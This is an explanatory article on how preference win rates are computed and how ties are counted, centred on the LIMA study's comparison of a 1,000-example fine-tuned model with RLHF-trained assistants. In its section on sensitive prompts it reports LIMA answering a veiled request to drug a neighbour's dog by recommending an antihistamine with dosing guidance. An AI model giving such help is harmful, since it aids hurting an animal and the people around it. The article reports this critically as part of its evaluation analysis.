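# Win rates in comparisons of small-data fine-tuning with RLHF-trained assistants

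## How two chat assistants are compared by preference

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model trained to answer requests. Developers usually train one in stages, first on a very large body of general text and then on much smaller sets of example answers and human judgments. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *LIMA* that the later stages can be very short. They tuned a model on 1,000 selected examples and reported that people often liked its answers at least as well as those of assistants that had far more training. The evidence for that claim, and for later ones like it, comes from comparisons in which a person or another language model reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge picks its answer.

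### From raw text to an assistant

In pretraining, the model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, at each point in a text. Training then adjusts the model to make the true next token more probable. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) pretrained Meta's openly released models on 2 trillion tokens. A pretrained model has learned many facts and techniques, but it still just continues text. For example, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more writing assignments, which might plausibly follow such a sentence on a web page.

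Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same next-token training, but on prompts paired with good answers, so that the model learns to produce similar answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations, and their SFT set contained about 13,000 prompts. Small-data fine-tuning is SFT on roughly a thousand to a few thousand selected examples, with no preference data.

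Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds judgments about answers. Ouyang and colleagues had contract labellers rank between four and nine answers to each prompt; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. They used the pairs to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single score r. The reward model's probability that a labeller prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), so equal scores mean even odds. Training raises the probability of the choices that labellers made. To produce InstructGPT, they then used a reinforcement-learning algorithm to adjust the SFT model so that its answers earned higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Other methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train on the pairs without a separate reward model. Preference optimisation is the general name for any training on pairs of better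 and worse answers, including RLHF.

### Why it matters whether a thousand examples are enough

Collecting human judgments is a bigger obstacle to RLHF than compute. By Ouyang and colleagues' figures, pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations a second), while SFT took 4.9 and RLHF 60, together under 2% of the pretraining compute. Touvron and colleagues wrote that tuning to human preferences can require a lot of annotation as well as compute, and that companies often do it in ways outsiders cannot easily reproduce. If fine-tuning on a thousand good examples worked as well, a university group could build a competitive assistant from a downloaded pretrained model.

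That practical argument has weakened since 2023, because preference data is now cheap enough for a small group to afford preference optimisation too. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that one human preference example costs about $1.30 in annotators' pay, while one that language models both write and label costs about one cent. In their helpfulness experiments, the synthetic data did at least as well as the human data at every budget where they trained on both, and most of the gain came within the first few hundred dollars.

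Ouyang and colleagues measured what RLHF added to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in their own models. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of an SFT model of the same size, built from the same pretrained model, 73.4 ± 2% of the time. Labellers who had supplied no training judgments showed similar preferences, which suggests that the result doesn't just reflect the tastes of those who had. If RLHF adds that much to a model fine-tuned on demonstrations for 13,000 prompts, one would not expect a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples to do very well against RLHF-trained rivals.

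### One comparison, from prompt to verdict

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a complete pairwise comparison between LLaMA-13B, a pretrained model with no tuning, and Vicuna-13B, the same model after SFT on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Both models received a multiple-choice question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, then a follow-up asking for three examples of how this affects the user's daily life. LLaMA-13B's examples were all variations on "increasing the money supply", while Vicuna-13B wrote a few sentences each on interest rates, inflation and employment.

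The experimenters labelled the two assistants A and B and gave both conversations to GPT-4 to judge. GPT-4 described A's answer as repetitive and B's as "relevant and accurate", and rated B more helpful, which counted as one win for Vicuna-13B, the model labelled B. The experimenters repeated this over many prompts and counted each assistant's wins.

Few readers would disagree with the choice, even though Vicuna's passage on interest rates gets the economics backwards. It says mortgages and car loans become more expensive when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, but such purchases tend to lower interest rates. GPT-4 either missed the mistake or preferred the answer despite it. A verdict records only which answer the judge preferred overall, and that answer may still be wrong.

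### What a protocol has to settle

Researchers comparing two assistants must first choose the prompts, the opposing assistant, the judge and the judge's instructions. They must also decide how to sample the answers, what order to show them in and how to count ties. Each of these choices can change the win rate.

Prompts can favour one side. Ouyang and colleagues tested on customer requests to earlier InstructGPT models, realised that this probably put plain GPT-3 at a disadvantage, and ran a second test on requests written for GPT-3. The choice of rival also affects the win rate, since any model looks good against a weak one. Many benchmarks therefore compute every model's win rate against a single baseline model. Ouyang and colleagues chose their largest SFT model as the baseline because its performance was near the middle of the models they compared. Results also vary because language models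 generate answers partly at random. Zhou and colleagues generated one answer per prompt from each model, and they warn that a model that usually does well can produce a weak answer by chance.

Judges, whether crowd workers, experts or language models, disagree with one another. Ouyang and colleagues' trained labellers agreed only about 73% of the time. Judges are also given instructions on what to value. Zheng and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but to ignore length, which is hard to do while rewarding detail. Some judges also favour whichever answer comes first. Touvron and colleagues swapped the order at random when they used GPT-4 as a judge. Zheng and colleagues showed the judge each pair in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. They recorded conflicting verdicts as ties, so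 some ties are pairs that the judge never rated as equal.

The wording of the tie option has a large effect of its own. Zhou and colleagues let raters choose "A is significantly better", "B is significantly better" or "neither is significantly better", which encourages a tie whenever the gap is small. Zheng and colleagues asked their human raters to use the tie button sparingly. The same two models could easily get quite different shares of ties under these two protocols.

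Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where users write the prompts and judge the answers. A visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad" (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The site then reveals the models' names. Only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn these votes into a rating for each model. The difference between two ratings determines the probability that one model beats the other, just as the difference between two reward scores does in RLHF. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined about 1.8 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and found that 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad".

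### Four ways to count the same verdicts

With a third of the verdicts naming no winner, the arithmetic of ties matters a good deal. Let W, T and L be the shares of prompts on which a model wins, ties and loses, so that W + T + L = 1. Researchers use at least four summaries:

- the strict win rate, W, which treats a tie as no better than a loss;
- the tie-or-better rate, W + T, which treats a tie as no worse than a win;
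- the half-credit win rate, W + T/2, which splits each tie between the two models;
- the win rate with ties excluded, W/(W + L), which drops the ties and uses only the decided prompts.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a small-data model meets an RLHF-trained rival on 300 prompts, and wins 90, ties 90 and loses 120.

| Summary | Small-data model | RLHF-trained rival |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, W | 30% | 40% |
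| Tie-or-better, W + T | 60% | 70% |
| Half-credit, W + T/2 | 45% | 55% |
| Ties excluded, W/(W + L) | 42.9% | 57.1% |

Judges preferred the small-data model's answer on 90 prompts and the other assistant's on 120, so the small-data model lost the comparison. The same result can be reported as a 30% win rate or, counting ties, as answers that were as good or better on 60% of prompts. A reader who sees only the 60% might well conclude that the small-data model won.

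The break-even mark is 50% only for the half-credit and ties-excluded rates, and the confusion comes from applying it to the other rates. With those two, the models' figures add up to 100%, so a model passes 50% exactly when it wins more often than it loses. Strict win rates add up to 1 − T, where T is the share of ties, and tie-or-better rates add up to 1 + T. With 30% ties, two evenly matched models would each have a strict win rate of 35% and a tie-or-better rate of 65%. To tell from a tie-or-better rate which model won, readers therefore also need the tie share or the other model's figure.

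Dropping ties also multiplies the distance from 50% by 1/(1 − T), which here turns a 5-point deficit into one of about 7 points, and it reduces the number of verdicts from 300 to 210. All four formulas appear in the literature or can be computed from figures published there. Touvron and colleagues excluded ties when they reported GPT-4's verdicts on Llama 2, while the headline figures in *LIMA* are tie-or-better rates.

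### Scores and answer keys

A judge can also mark a single answer on its own. Ouyang and colleagues collected marks from 1 to 7 alongside their comparisons, and Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 mark answers out of 10. Single-answer scoring scales better, since 50 models make 1,225 possible pairs but only 50 sets of answers to mark. Its weakness is that the marks depend on each judge's standard. Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise voting for Arena because they saw little hope of getting thousands of strangers to apply the same grading scale.

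Arena's own votes support them. A "Both are bad" vote is an absolute rating inside a pairwise system, and Chen and colleagues tracked these votes for pairs of models that never changed. Between January and August 2024, the share of these votes rose by 1.91 percentage points a month, while the stronger model's share of the decided votes showed no trend. People became harder to please but kept preferring the same models. A pairwise preference doesn't show whether the winning answer was good. The choice of formula matters here too, because a strict win rate would have fallen over those months as fewer voters chose a winner, while a rate that leaves out undecided votes would have held steady.

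Capability benchmarks use a program or an answer key, rather than preference, to decide whether each response is correct. One example is MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Preference and capability don't always improve together, as Zheng and colleagues found when they tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 3,000 selected conversations. GPT-4's average mark for the model's answers rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while the model's MMLU score rose from 35.2 to 37.3. Tuning on the full set of conversations, about 77 times as much text, barely changed the average mark (6.00) but raised the MMLU score to 47.1, a benefit that the marks alone would not have shown.

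### The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues drew a conclusion from their comparisons that goes well beyond which answers people like. Their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". Under this hypothesis, alignment, their word for the tuning that follows, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users", meaning how to answer. If this is right, they add, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model.

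A win rate does not measure where a model's knowledge came from, so it can test the hypothesis only indirectly, through the corollary. If tuning mainly teaches a manner of answering, then a thousand good examples should be enough to teach it, and large amounts of further feedback should add little that a user would notice. A model tuned on so few examples should therefore be competitive with RLHF-trained assistants. If it had lost nearly every comparison, the corollary would have been in serious doubt. That did not happen, and Zhou and colleagues wrote that competing with the state of the art after so little tuning "strongly supports" the hypothesis.

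The inference depends on the judges noticing gaps in knowledge and skill. If they respond mostly to format and tone, a model that gets those right will do well even where RLHF has made its rivals more capable, and the win rate won't show whether the hypothesis is true. The models' pretraining can also differ. Ouyang and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT on top of one pretrained model, but Zhou and colleagues compared their model with RLHF-trained assistants from other companies, which had done their own pretraining. A good result against those assistants could be due as much to a strong starting model as to the thousand examples.

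## The LIMA study of May 2023

Zhou and colleagues made LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment") by supervised fine-tuning of LLaMA 65B, Meta's pretrained 65-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 prompts and answers. They compared it with five other assistants on 300 prompts. Their abstract gives three of the results: LIMA tied or won in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

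### The thousand examples

| Source | Examples | Average answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit, r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 334 |

Three-quarters of the examples came from public websites. Zhou and colleagues took highly rated questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, along with the top answer to each if it scored at least 10. They then filtered out answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, and answers that used the first person or referred to other replies. They took the bodies of how-to articles from wikiHow and changed the usual opening "This article" to "The following answer". Popular replies on Reddit tend to be jokes, so they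 selected fiction from its r/WritingPrompts forum by hand.

The LIMA paper describes the other 250 examples as manually written, although 50 of these are lightly edited items from Super-Natural Instructions, an existing collection of language tasks. For the remaining 200, some of the researchers (Group A) supplied the prompts, and the team wrote the answers in a consistent tone. Many of the answers begin by acknowledging the question. Thirteen training prompts are requests for something harmful, which the team answered by refusing in whole or in part and explaining why.

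These rules select for style as well as quality. The wikiHow articles are a fifth of the examples but about half of the roughly 750,000 tokens, and the Stack Exchange filter removed every short answer. A model that imitates this material will tend to write long, orderly explanations.

Zhou and colleagues also changed the training set in response to early failures. On a separate set of 50 development prompts from Group A, the model often mishandled requests for a particular structure, such as a summary in bullet points. Adding six examples with formatting constraints improved the answers greatly. The new model could write a marketing plan under the headings a user asked for, although no training example was a marketing plan. The fact that six examples were enough fits the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis rather well. But the figure of 1,000 training examples leaves out the work of finding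 out which examples the model needed.

### Choosing a checkpoint by hand

Training ran for 15 epochs, or passes through the data, in batches of 32 examples, while the learning rate fell from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶. Researchers normally decide when to stop by watching perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it hasn't trained on. Rising perplexity usually means the model is memorising its examples. LIMA's perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange items rose during training, but ChatGPT's grades for the quality of its answers rose too.

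Zhou and colleagues therefore ignored perplexity and used answers to the 50 development prompts to pick a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from between the fifth and tenth epochs. Because people chose the version whose answers they liked best, human preferences had some influence on the result, though far less than in RLHF, which can use tens of thousands of comparisons. The phrase "no human preference modeling" in the abstract doesn't rule out this influence.

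### Five rivals and one answer each

A second group of the researchers (Group B) wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, drawing on their own interests and those of their friends. The other 70 were questions from Reddit's r/AskReddit forum. The prompts were short, about 30 tokens on average.

Zhou and colleagues made one of the five comparison models themselves, by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B on the 52,000 machine-generated examples of the Alpaca dataset. The other four came from companies. OpenAI's DaVinci003 (text-davinci-003) is the clearest case of an RLHF-trained model. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains that OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning against a reward model, but trained its predecessor on demonstrations and highly scored samples. OpenAI also used RLHF to train GPT-4. Anthropic trained Claude, a 52-billion-parameter model, with reinforcement learning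 from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the preference judgments. Zhou and colleagues describe Bard only as built on PaLM, a Google language model, and don't say how Google tuned it.

The LIMA researchers collected the rivals' answers throughout April 2023, when the products were still changing. Google had upgraded Bard's reasoning and mathematics on March 31, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google upgrades Bard with technology from its cutting-edge PaLM language model* (2023). The results apply only to the versions tested, and the same names now refer to far stronger models.

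Each model gave one answer per prompt, of up to 2,048 tokens. Zhou and colleagues used nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, which draws each token from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least 90%, and a temperature of 0.7, which further favours the most likely tokens. A repetition penalty of 1.2 discouraged the model from reusing tokens. They don't say whether every company's service let them choose these values.

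Crowd workers then saw a prompt with two unlabelled answers in random order. The instructions told them to imagine that they had a super-intelligent AI assistant and needed help with the question, and asked, "Which answer best satisfies your needs?" They could rate one answer significantly better or say that neither was. The instructions did not tell them to check facts. A worker who doesn't know whether an answer about tax law is right, for example, has to judge it by how helpful it looks.

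### What the people and GPT-4 chose

Zhou and colleagues repeated the full comparison with GPT-4 as the judge, using the same instructions and answers. All figures below are percentages of the 300 prompts, and a win means the judge preferred LIMA's answer.

| Rival | People: win | People: tie | People: loss | GPT-4: win | GPT-4: tie | GPT-4: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53 | 21 | 26 | 64 | 19 | 17 |
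| DaVinci003 | 44 | 21 | 35 | 54 | 23 | 23 |
| Bard | 33 | 25 | 42 | 27 | 26 | 47 |
| Claude | 24 | 22 | 54 | 14 | 23 | 63 |
| GPT-4 | 18 | 25 | 57 | 19 | 15 | 66 |

LIMA won more often than it lost against Alpaca 65B and DaVinci003, and lost more often than it won against Bard, Claude and GPT-4. The body of the paper reports that people typically preferred those three, and adds that LIMA's answer was at least as good as Bard's 58% of the time. The abstract includes the 58% figure but omits that people preferred Bard's answer in 42% of comparisons and LIMA's in 33%.

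The rerun with GPT-4 gave the same winner in all five comparisons, and Zhou and colleagues say that it corroborates the human study, but all five margins were wider with GPT-4 as judge. LIMA's lead over DaVinci003, counted as wins minus losses, was 9 points with human judges and 31 with GPT-4. Its deficit against Claude was 30 points with human judges and 49 with GPT-4.

GPT-4 preferred LIMA's answer to its own on 19% of prompts, and people preferred LIMA's answer to GPT-4's on 18%. GPT-4's answers beat LIMA's 66% of the time when GPT-4 was the judge and 57% when people were. Claude's answers also did 9 percentage points better against LIMA's when GPT-4 was the judge, so these results give no sign that GPT-4 especially favours its own writing.

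### How far the judges agreed

Zhou and colleagues had crowd workers, members of the research team and GPT-4 all rate the same 50 pairs of answers to measure how well the judges agreed. Under their measure, which they call tie-discounted accuracy, two judges earn one point for a pair if they give the same verdict, half a point if exactly one of them declares a tie, and nothing if they pick opposite winners. The agreement score is the average over the pairs.

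| Judges compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Crowd worker and crowd worker | 82% |
| Crowd worker and researcher | 81% |
| Researcher and researcher | 78% |
| Crowd worker and GPT-4 | 78% |
| Researcher and GPT-4 | 79% |

Because of the half points, these figures are higher than plain agreement rates would be. Across the five rivals, the human verdicts averaged 34.4% wins for LIMA, 22.8% ties and 42.8% losses. Two judges who picked verdicts at random in those proportions would score about 53%. A judge who called every pair a tie would score about 61% against the same verdicts. The 73% among Ouyang and colleagues' labellers is therefore not directly comparable with the 82% here.

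Still, 82% agreement is well above chance, so the judges were clearly responding to some of the same qualities in the answers. But a screening round had kept only the crowd workers with the highest agreement scores, and a less selected group might have agreed less.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was on a par with human annotators. The gap between 82% and 78% agreement is two points out of 50, which does not establish either that GPT-4 differs from a human annotator or that the two are interchangeable. Two judges can also agree on most pairs while one of them more often favors the system they both prefer overall in the rest, which would produce the wider margins in the rerun.

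### Grades, unsafe answers and conversations

The researchers also graded 50 randomly chosen LIMA answers without comparing them to another model's. They marked each answer as excellent, a pass or a fail, which meant it didn't meet the requirements of the prompt. Half were excellent, 38% passed and 12%, or six answers, failed.

Of the 50 prompts, 43 resembled some training example in format, for instance by asking for advice or a letter. To test LIMA on unfamiliar kinds of request, Zhou and colleagues added 13 more prompts to the other seven. Of these 20 answers, 45% were excellent, 35% passed and 20% failed. They took this as a sign that the model generalises well, which may be right, but 20 answers are too few to distinguish a failure rate of four in 20 from one of six in 50 or from one twice as high. They did not grade any other model's answers in this way, so it is hard to know whether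 50% excellent was good for April 2023.

Another 30 prompts from the test set were potentially sensitive. LIMA responded safely to 80% of them, including six of the ten with malicious intent. It did worse when the intent was implicit. When a user wanted to "slip something" into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and gave guidelines for the dose. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *MetaAI*, objects that the researchers picked most of the test prompts themselves and never gave the 30 sensitive ones to Bard, Claude or GPT-4 for comparison. Companies use RLHF partly to make unsafe answers rare, so a study of what RLHF adds should have compared the models on these prompts. LIMA, which was trained without RLHF, answered four of the ten malicious requests unsafely, which is not encouraging.

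The dialogue experiment is more persuasive. LIMA's 1,000 training examples were all single exchanges, and in six of ten live conversations with the researchers, it failed to follow the prompt within three interactions. In one, the user asked it to condense an essay about the Moon landing into a sentence, and it returned the essay's first line. Zhou and colleagues then collected 30 multi-turn dialogues, writing ten themselves and adapting 20 from Stack Exchange comment threads. They fine-tuned the pretrained model again on all 1,030 examples and repeated the conversations from the same starting prompts.

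With 30 dialogues added to the training data, failures fell from 15 of 42 turns to one of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. The new model's conversation was significantly better overall in seven cases and tied in three. Both versions started from the same pretrained model and differed only by those 30 examples. Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach a model to keep track of a conversation from nothing, so most of that ability must already have been present after pretraining. Ten conversations graded by the people who built the model are weak evidence, but this comparison tests the hypothesis more directly than any of the five win rates.

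LIMA's results in the main study depended heavily on the format. The 300 test prompts were single requests, and the version of LIMA tested had not been trained on the dialogues. LIMA would have been a much weaker opponent for the four commercial models if the judges had read whole conversations.

### What the 7B experiments measured

To find out why so few examples were enough, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on several datasets. They used at least 2,000 examples because training on 1,000 was less stable with a model of this size. Each model answered every test prompt five times, and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) graded the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

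Filtered Stack Exchange data gave an average grade of 3.83, compared with 3.33 for the same amount of unfiltered data. The researchers attribute the difference to answer quality. wikiHow data, which they regard as equally good but less varied because every prompt asks how to do something, gave 3.49. They concede that the two websites may differ in other ways too. When they increased the filtered Stack Exchange data from 2,000 examples to 32,000, the grades stayed flat.

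The grading scale limits what that plateau can show. A grade of 4 requires detail, while a 5 goes to an insightful answer that isn't well organised. For a 6, the answer must also be easy to follow, with headings, bullet points or numbered lists. No grade mentions factual accuracy. If extra examples had made the model right more often without changing how its answers looked, the grades would have reflected little of the gain. Zheng and colleagues saw this kind of improvement when they scaled up their Vicuna data.

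*Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023) reports a different result for data quantity. In its method, a model writes an instruction that a passage of web text might answer, then rates the resulting pairs, and the researchers keep the best. When they fine-tuned the same 7B LLaMA on increasing amounts of this data, its win rate against DaVinci003 kept rising only if they used the selected pairs. They also fitted the formula w = α log N + C to several datasets, where w is the win rate, N the number of examples and α the speed of improvement. α was 6.95 for their own data and 2.86 for LIMA's.

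The two findings can both be true. Zhou and colleagues kept adding examples from a single website, Stack Exchange, and they suggest that the variety of prompts matters more than the number. Text from across the web adds variety as the set grows. The plateau may therefore be due more to the use of Stack Exchange than to a general limit of fine-tuning.

### Different base models and different products

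Alpaca 65B was the only one of the five models compared with LIMA that started from the same pretrained model. Both had supervised fine-tuning and differed only in the examples used, so the comparison is fairly well controlled. It supports the claim that 1,000 carefully chosen examples can produce better results than 52,000 generated ones, but it provides no evidence about RLHF because Alpaca was trained without it.

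The comparisons that involve preference training change several things at once. DaVinci003 and LIMA had different pretraining, demonstrations and developers. Zhou and colleagues call LIMA's win "striking" because DaVinci003 had been through a "supposedly superior alignment method". However, LLaMA 65B, from which LIMA was fine-tuned, may have been the stronger pretrained model, which would make the win less striking.

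GPT-4 may have beaten LIMA because of better pretraining, with RLHF contributing little. Zhou and colleagues also rightly note that some rivals were highly tuned products whose developers may have trained them on millions of real user prompts, which set a very high bar. Because the study compares finished systems, neither LIMA's losses nor its win over DaVinci003 can show whether RLHF is necessary.

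To isolate the effect of RLHF, one would fine-tune LLaMA 65B on the 1,000 examples, apply RLHF to a second copy, and have people compare the two. Ouyang and colleagues made this kind of comparison on GPT-3. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* allows a similar check on LLaMA. It reports win rates against DaVinci003 on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts with GPT-4 as judge, but does not list ties separately. A 33B model from the OpenAssistant project scored 54.97% after SFT, and the project's RLHF model of the same size scored 66.52%. LIMA, at 65B, scored 62.70%. RLHF thus seems to add something that GPT-4 rewards, at least on top of that project's demonstrations, but these results do not show how much it would have added to LIMA.

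### Familiar prompts and missing lengths

Group A wrote prompts for the training set and Group B wrote most of the test set, a division meant to keep the two sets separate. According to a footnote, the separation was incomplete because "significant contact between the groups" before the annotation left them with some shared assumptions. Both groups were also language-model researchers writing about what interested them and their friends. One training prompt was about how to cope with a first visit to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Of 50 sampled test prompts, 43 resembled a training example in format, so LIMA's training had prepared it for this test in a way that the commercial assistants' training had not.

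LIMA also did well against DaVinci003 on prompts that its makers hadn't written, scoring 62.70% on AlpacaEval. In the original rerun with GPT-4 as judge, it would have scored 65.5% if each tie counted as half a win. The two figures are close enough to suggest that the choice of prompts mattered little for this judge and this opponent.

A more serious gap is that Zhou and colleagues list the average length of the training answers but not of the answers that the judges compared, for LIMA or for any rival. Judges often prefer longer answers, and LIMA's were probably longer than Alpaca's. In *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a model tuned on the LIMA examples wrote 212 tokens per answer on average, while the same pretrained model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples wrote 86. If the 65B models differed by a similar amount, some of LIMA's 53% to 26% win over Alpaca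 could be due to length. People often want detail from an assistant, so preferring the longer answer isn't necessarily a mistake, but the published figures can't separate a preference for useful detail from a preference for length itself. They also don't show whether DaVinci003's answers were longer or shorter than LIMA's.

### From the result to the hypothesis

*MetaAI* also criticises the study for running no capability benchmarks, although the hypothesis is about knowledge and capabilities. Two commenters on the post disagree. One thinks human evaluation is generally better than most benchmarks, whose questions may have leaked into the training data, and the other notes that alignment training isn't expected to raise scores on tests like MMLU. The second reply has some merit, but that expectation is close to the hypothesis itself, and running a benchmark before and after fine-tuning would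 have tested it directly.

The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is vague, which is part of the difficulty. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that it never defines "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats", and they propose a measurable version. For a task T, a target score δ and a pretrained model with weights θ, the complexity C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches δ on T given access to the weights. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would require a very long program by themselves require only a short one once a pretrained model is available. A script that fine-tunes LLaMA on the LIMA examples is one such program, and its length includes the examples.

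In experiments on mathematics, translation and instruction following, programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks. With a model fresh from pretraining, the best scores typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. Later training allowed a fully trained assistant to reach the same scores with far shorter programs.

Whether a thousand fine-tuning examples are enough depends on the quality required. LIMA, which used that many, did better than DaVinci003 with human judges but did not match Claude or GPT-4. This is good evidence that fine-tuning on a small dataset can reach a respectable level. The study doesn't show how much preference optimisation would have further improved the same pretrained model, which someone deciding whether to pay for RLHF would want to know.

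Zhou and colleagues note that writing training examples like LIMA's takes a lot of mental effort and is difficult to scale up. They also say that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product, and that an adversarial prompt or unlucky sampling can often produce a weak answer. In their grading, 12% of answers failed. If that rate held in use and failures were independent, a user who asked ten questions would have roughly a 72% chance of getting at least one failed answer.

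## Recounting the LIMA result

Zhou and colleagues' headline figures for LIMA are the percentages of prompts on which its answer was "either equivalent or strictly preferred": 43% against GPT-4, 58% against Bard and 65% against DaVinci003. The other three summaries can be calculated from the same verdicts, as can the tie-or-better rate that each rival's developer could have reported.

| Rival | LIMA, strict | LIMA, tie-or-better | Rival, tie-or-better | LIMA, half-credit | LIMA, ties excluded |
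|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 74% | 47% | 63.5% | 67.1% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 65% | 56% | 54.5% | 55.7% |
| Bard | 33% | 58% | 67% | 45.5% | 44.0% |
| Claude | 24% | 46% | 76% | 35.0% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 43% | 82% | 30.5% | 24.0% |

GPT-4 tied with or beat LIMA on 82% of prompts, which makes LIMA's 43% look much less impressive. OpenAI could have reported just as accurately that DaVinci003's answers were equivalent or preferred to LIMA's on 56% of prompts, even though LIMA won more prompts than DaVinci003 did.

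LIMA beats Alpaca 65B and loses to Claude and GPT-4 however the ties are split. If the raters had to pick a winner for every prompt, LIMA's share of wins would fall between its strict win rate, which gives every tie to the rival, and its tie-or-better rate, which gives every tie to LIMA. That range is 53–74% against Alpaca 65B, 24–46% against Claude and 18–43% against GPT-4. Against DaVinci003 (44–65%) and Bard (33–58%), the range includes 50%, so the ties could decide the winner.

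### The objection on LessWrong

*MetaAI* argues that the abstract's 43% sounds good only because it combines ties with wins. It also objects to calling the ties "equivalent", because the raters had chosen "neither is significantly better", which a person can choose while slightly preferring one answer.

The critic then estimated which way those slight preferences went. Suppose that on each prompt LIMA has some advantage D over its rival, negative when the rival's answer is better, and that D varies from prompt to prompt along a normal curve. A rater calls one answer significantly better only if D exceeds a threshold ε in that answer's favour. Measure D in standard deviations, and write m for its mean and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution. Then:

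- LIMA's share of wins is W = Φ(m − ε);
- its share of losses is L = 1 − Φ(m + ε);
- adding the two inverses cancels ε and leaves m = ½[Φ⁻¹(W) + Φ⁻¹(1 − L)];
- LIMA's share of the prompts with no ties allowed is Φ(m).

For DaVinci003, Φ⁻¹(0.44) is −0.151 and Φ⁻¹(0.65) is 0.385, so m is 0.117 and Φ(m) is 54.7%. The critic's script truncates decimals, so the post gives 54% to 46%. The other estimates for LIMA are 64% against Alpaca 65B, 45% against Bard, 34% against Claude and 29% against GPT-4.

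These figures are all within about one point of the half-credit rates in the table, with the largest gap for GPT-4. The ties occupy a narrow band around zero, where the normal curve is fairly flat, so the model splits them almost evenly, with slightly more going to the stronger side. The model also solves for two unknowns from two observed numbers, so it can fit any set of results exactly, and no single comparison can show it to be wrong.

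The Davidson model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to allow ties, gives a different answer. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) describes using it to rank language models. If two models have strengths a and b, the chances of a win, a tie and a loss for the first are in the proportions a : ν√(ab) : b, where ν sets how common ties are. With only two models, the best estimate of a/b is the first model's wins divided by its losses, so ties don't affect it. LIMA's strength relative to GPT-4's is then 18 to 57, or 24% of the total, which is the same as its win rate with ties excluded. LIMA's win rate against GPT-4 is therefore 24%, 29% or 30.5% depending on an assumption about ties that Zhou and colleagues' data can't settle, though all three figures mean a heavy defeat.

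The critic also complained that counting preferences ignores how bad the bad answers are. Suppose chatbot A is slightly better than chatbot B, except that it abuses the user one time in ten. The critic argues that LIMA's test would rank A higher. It would if raters had to choose every time, since A would win 90% of the prompts. But under the wording the raters saw, a slight advantage counts as a tie, so B would win 10% of the prompts and A none. The threshold that makes "equivalent" misleading also stops small advantages from outweighing serious failures. Even so, A's tie-or-better rate would be 90%, and a reader who saw only that figure would not know about the abuse.

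One commenter on the post called the critique a bit overstated. The commenter cited the risk that benchmark questions have leaked into training data and also distrusted the way many benchmarks are built. Crowd-sourced ones contain wrong or useless questions, and tests such as TruthfulQA, whose makers selected questions partly because a model got them wrong, are hard to interpret. The commenter added that GPT-4 was the best model available outside OpenAI, so doing even reasonably well against it meant competing with the state of the art. That is a much harder test than comparison with a model trained with the same compute.

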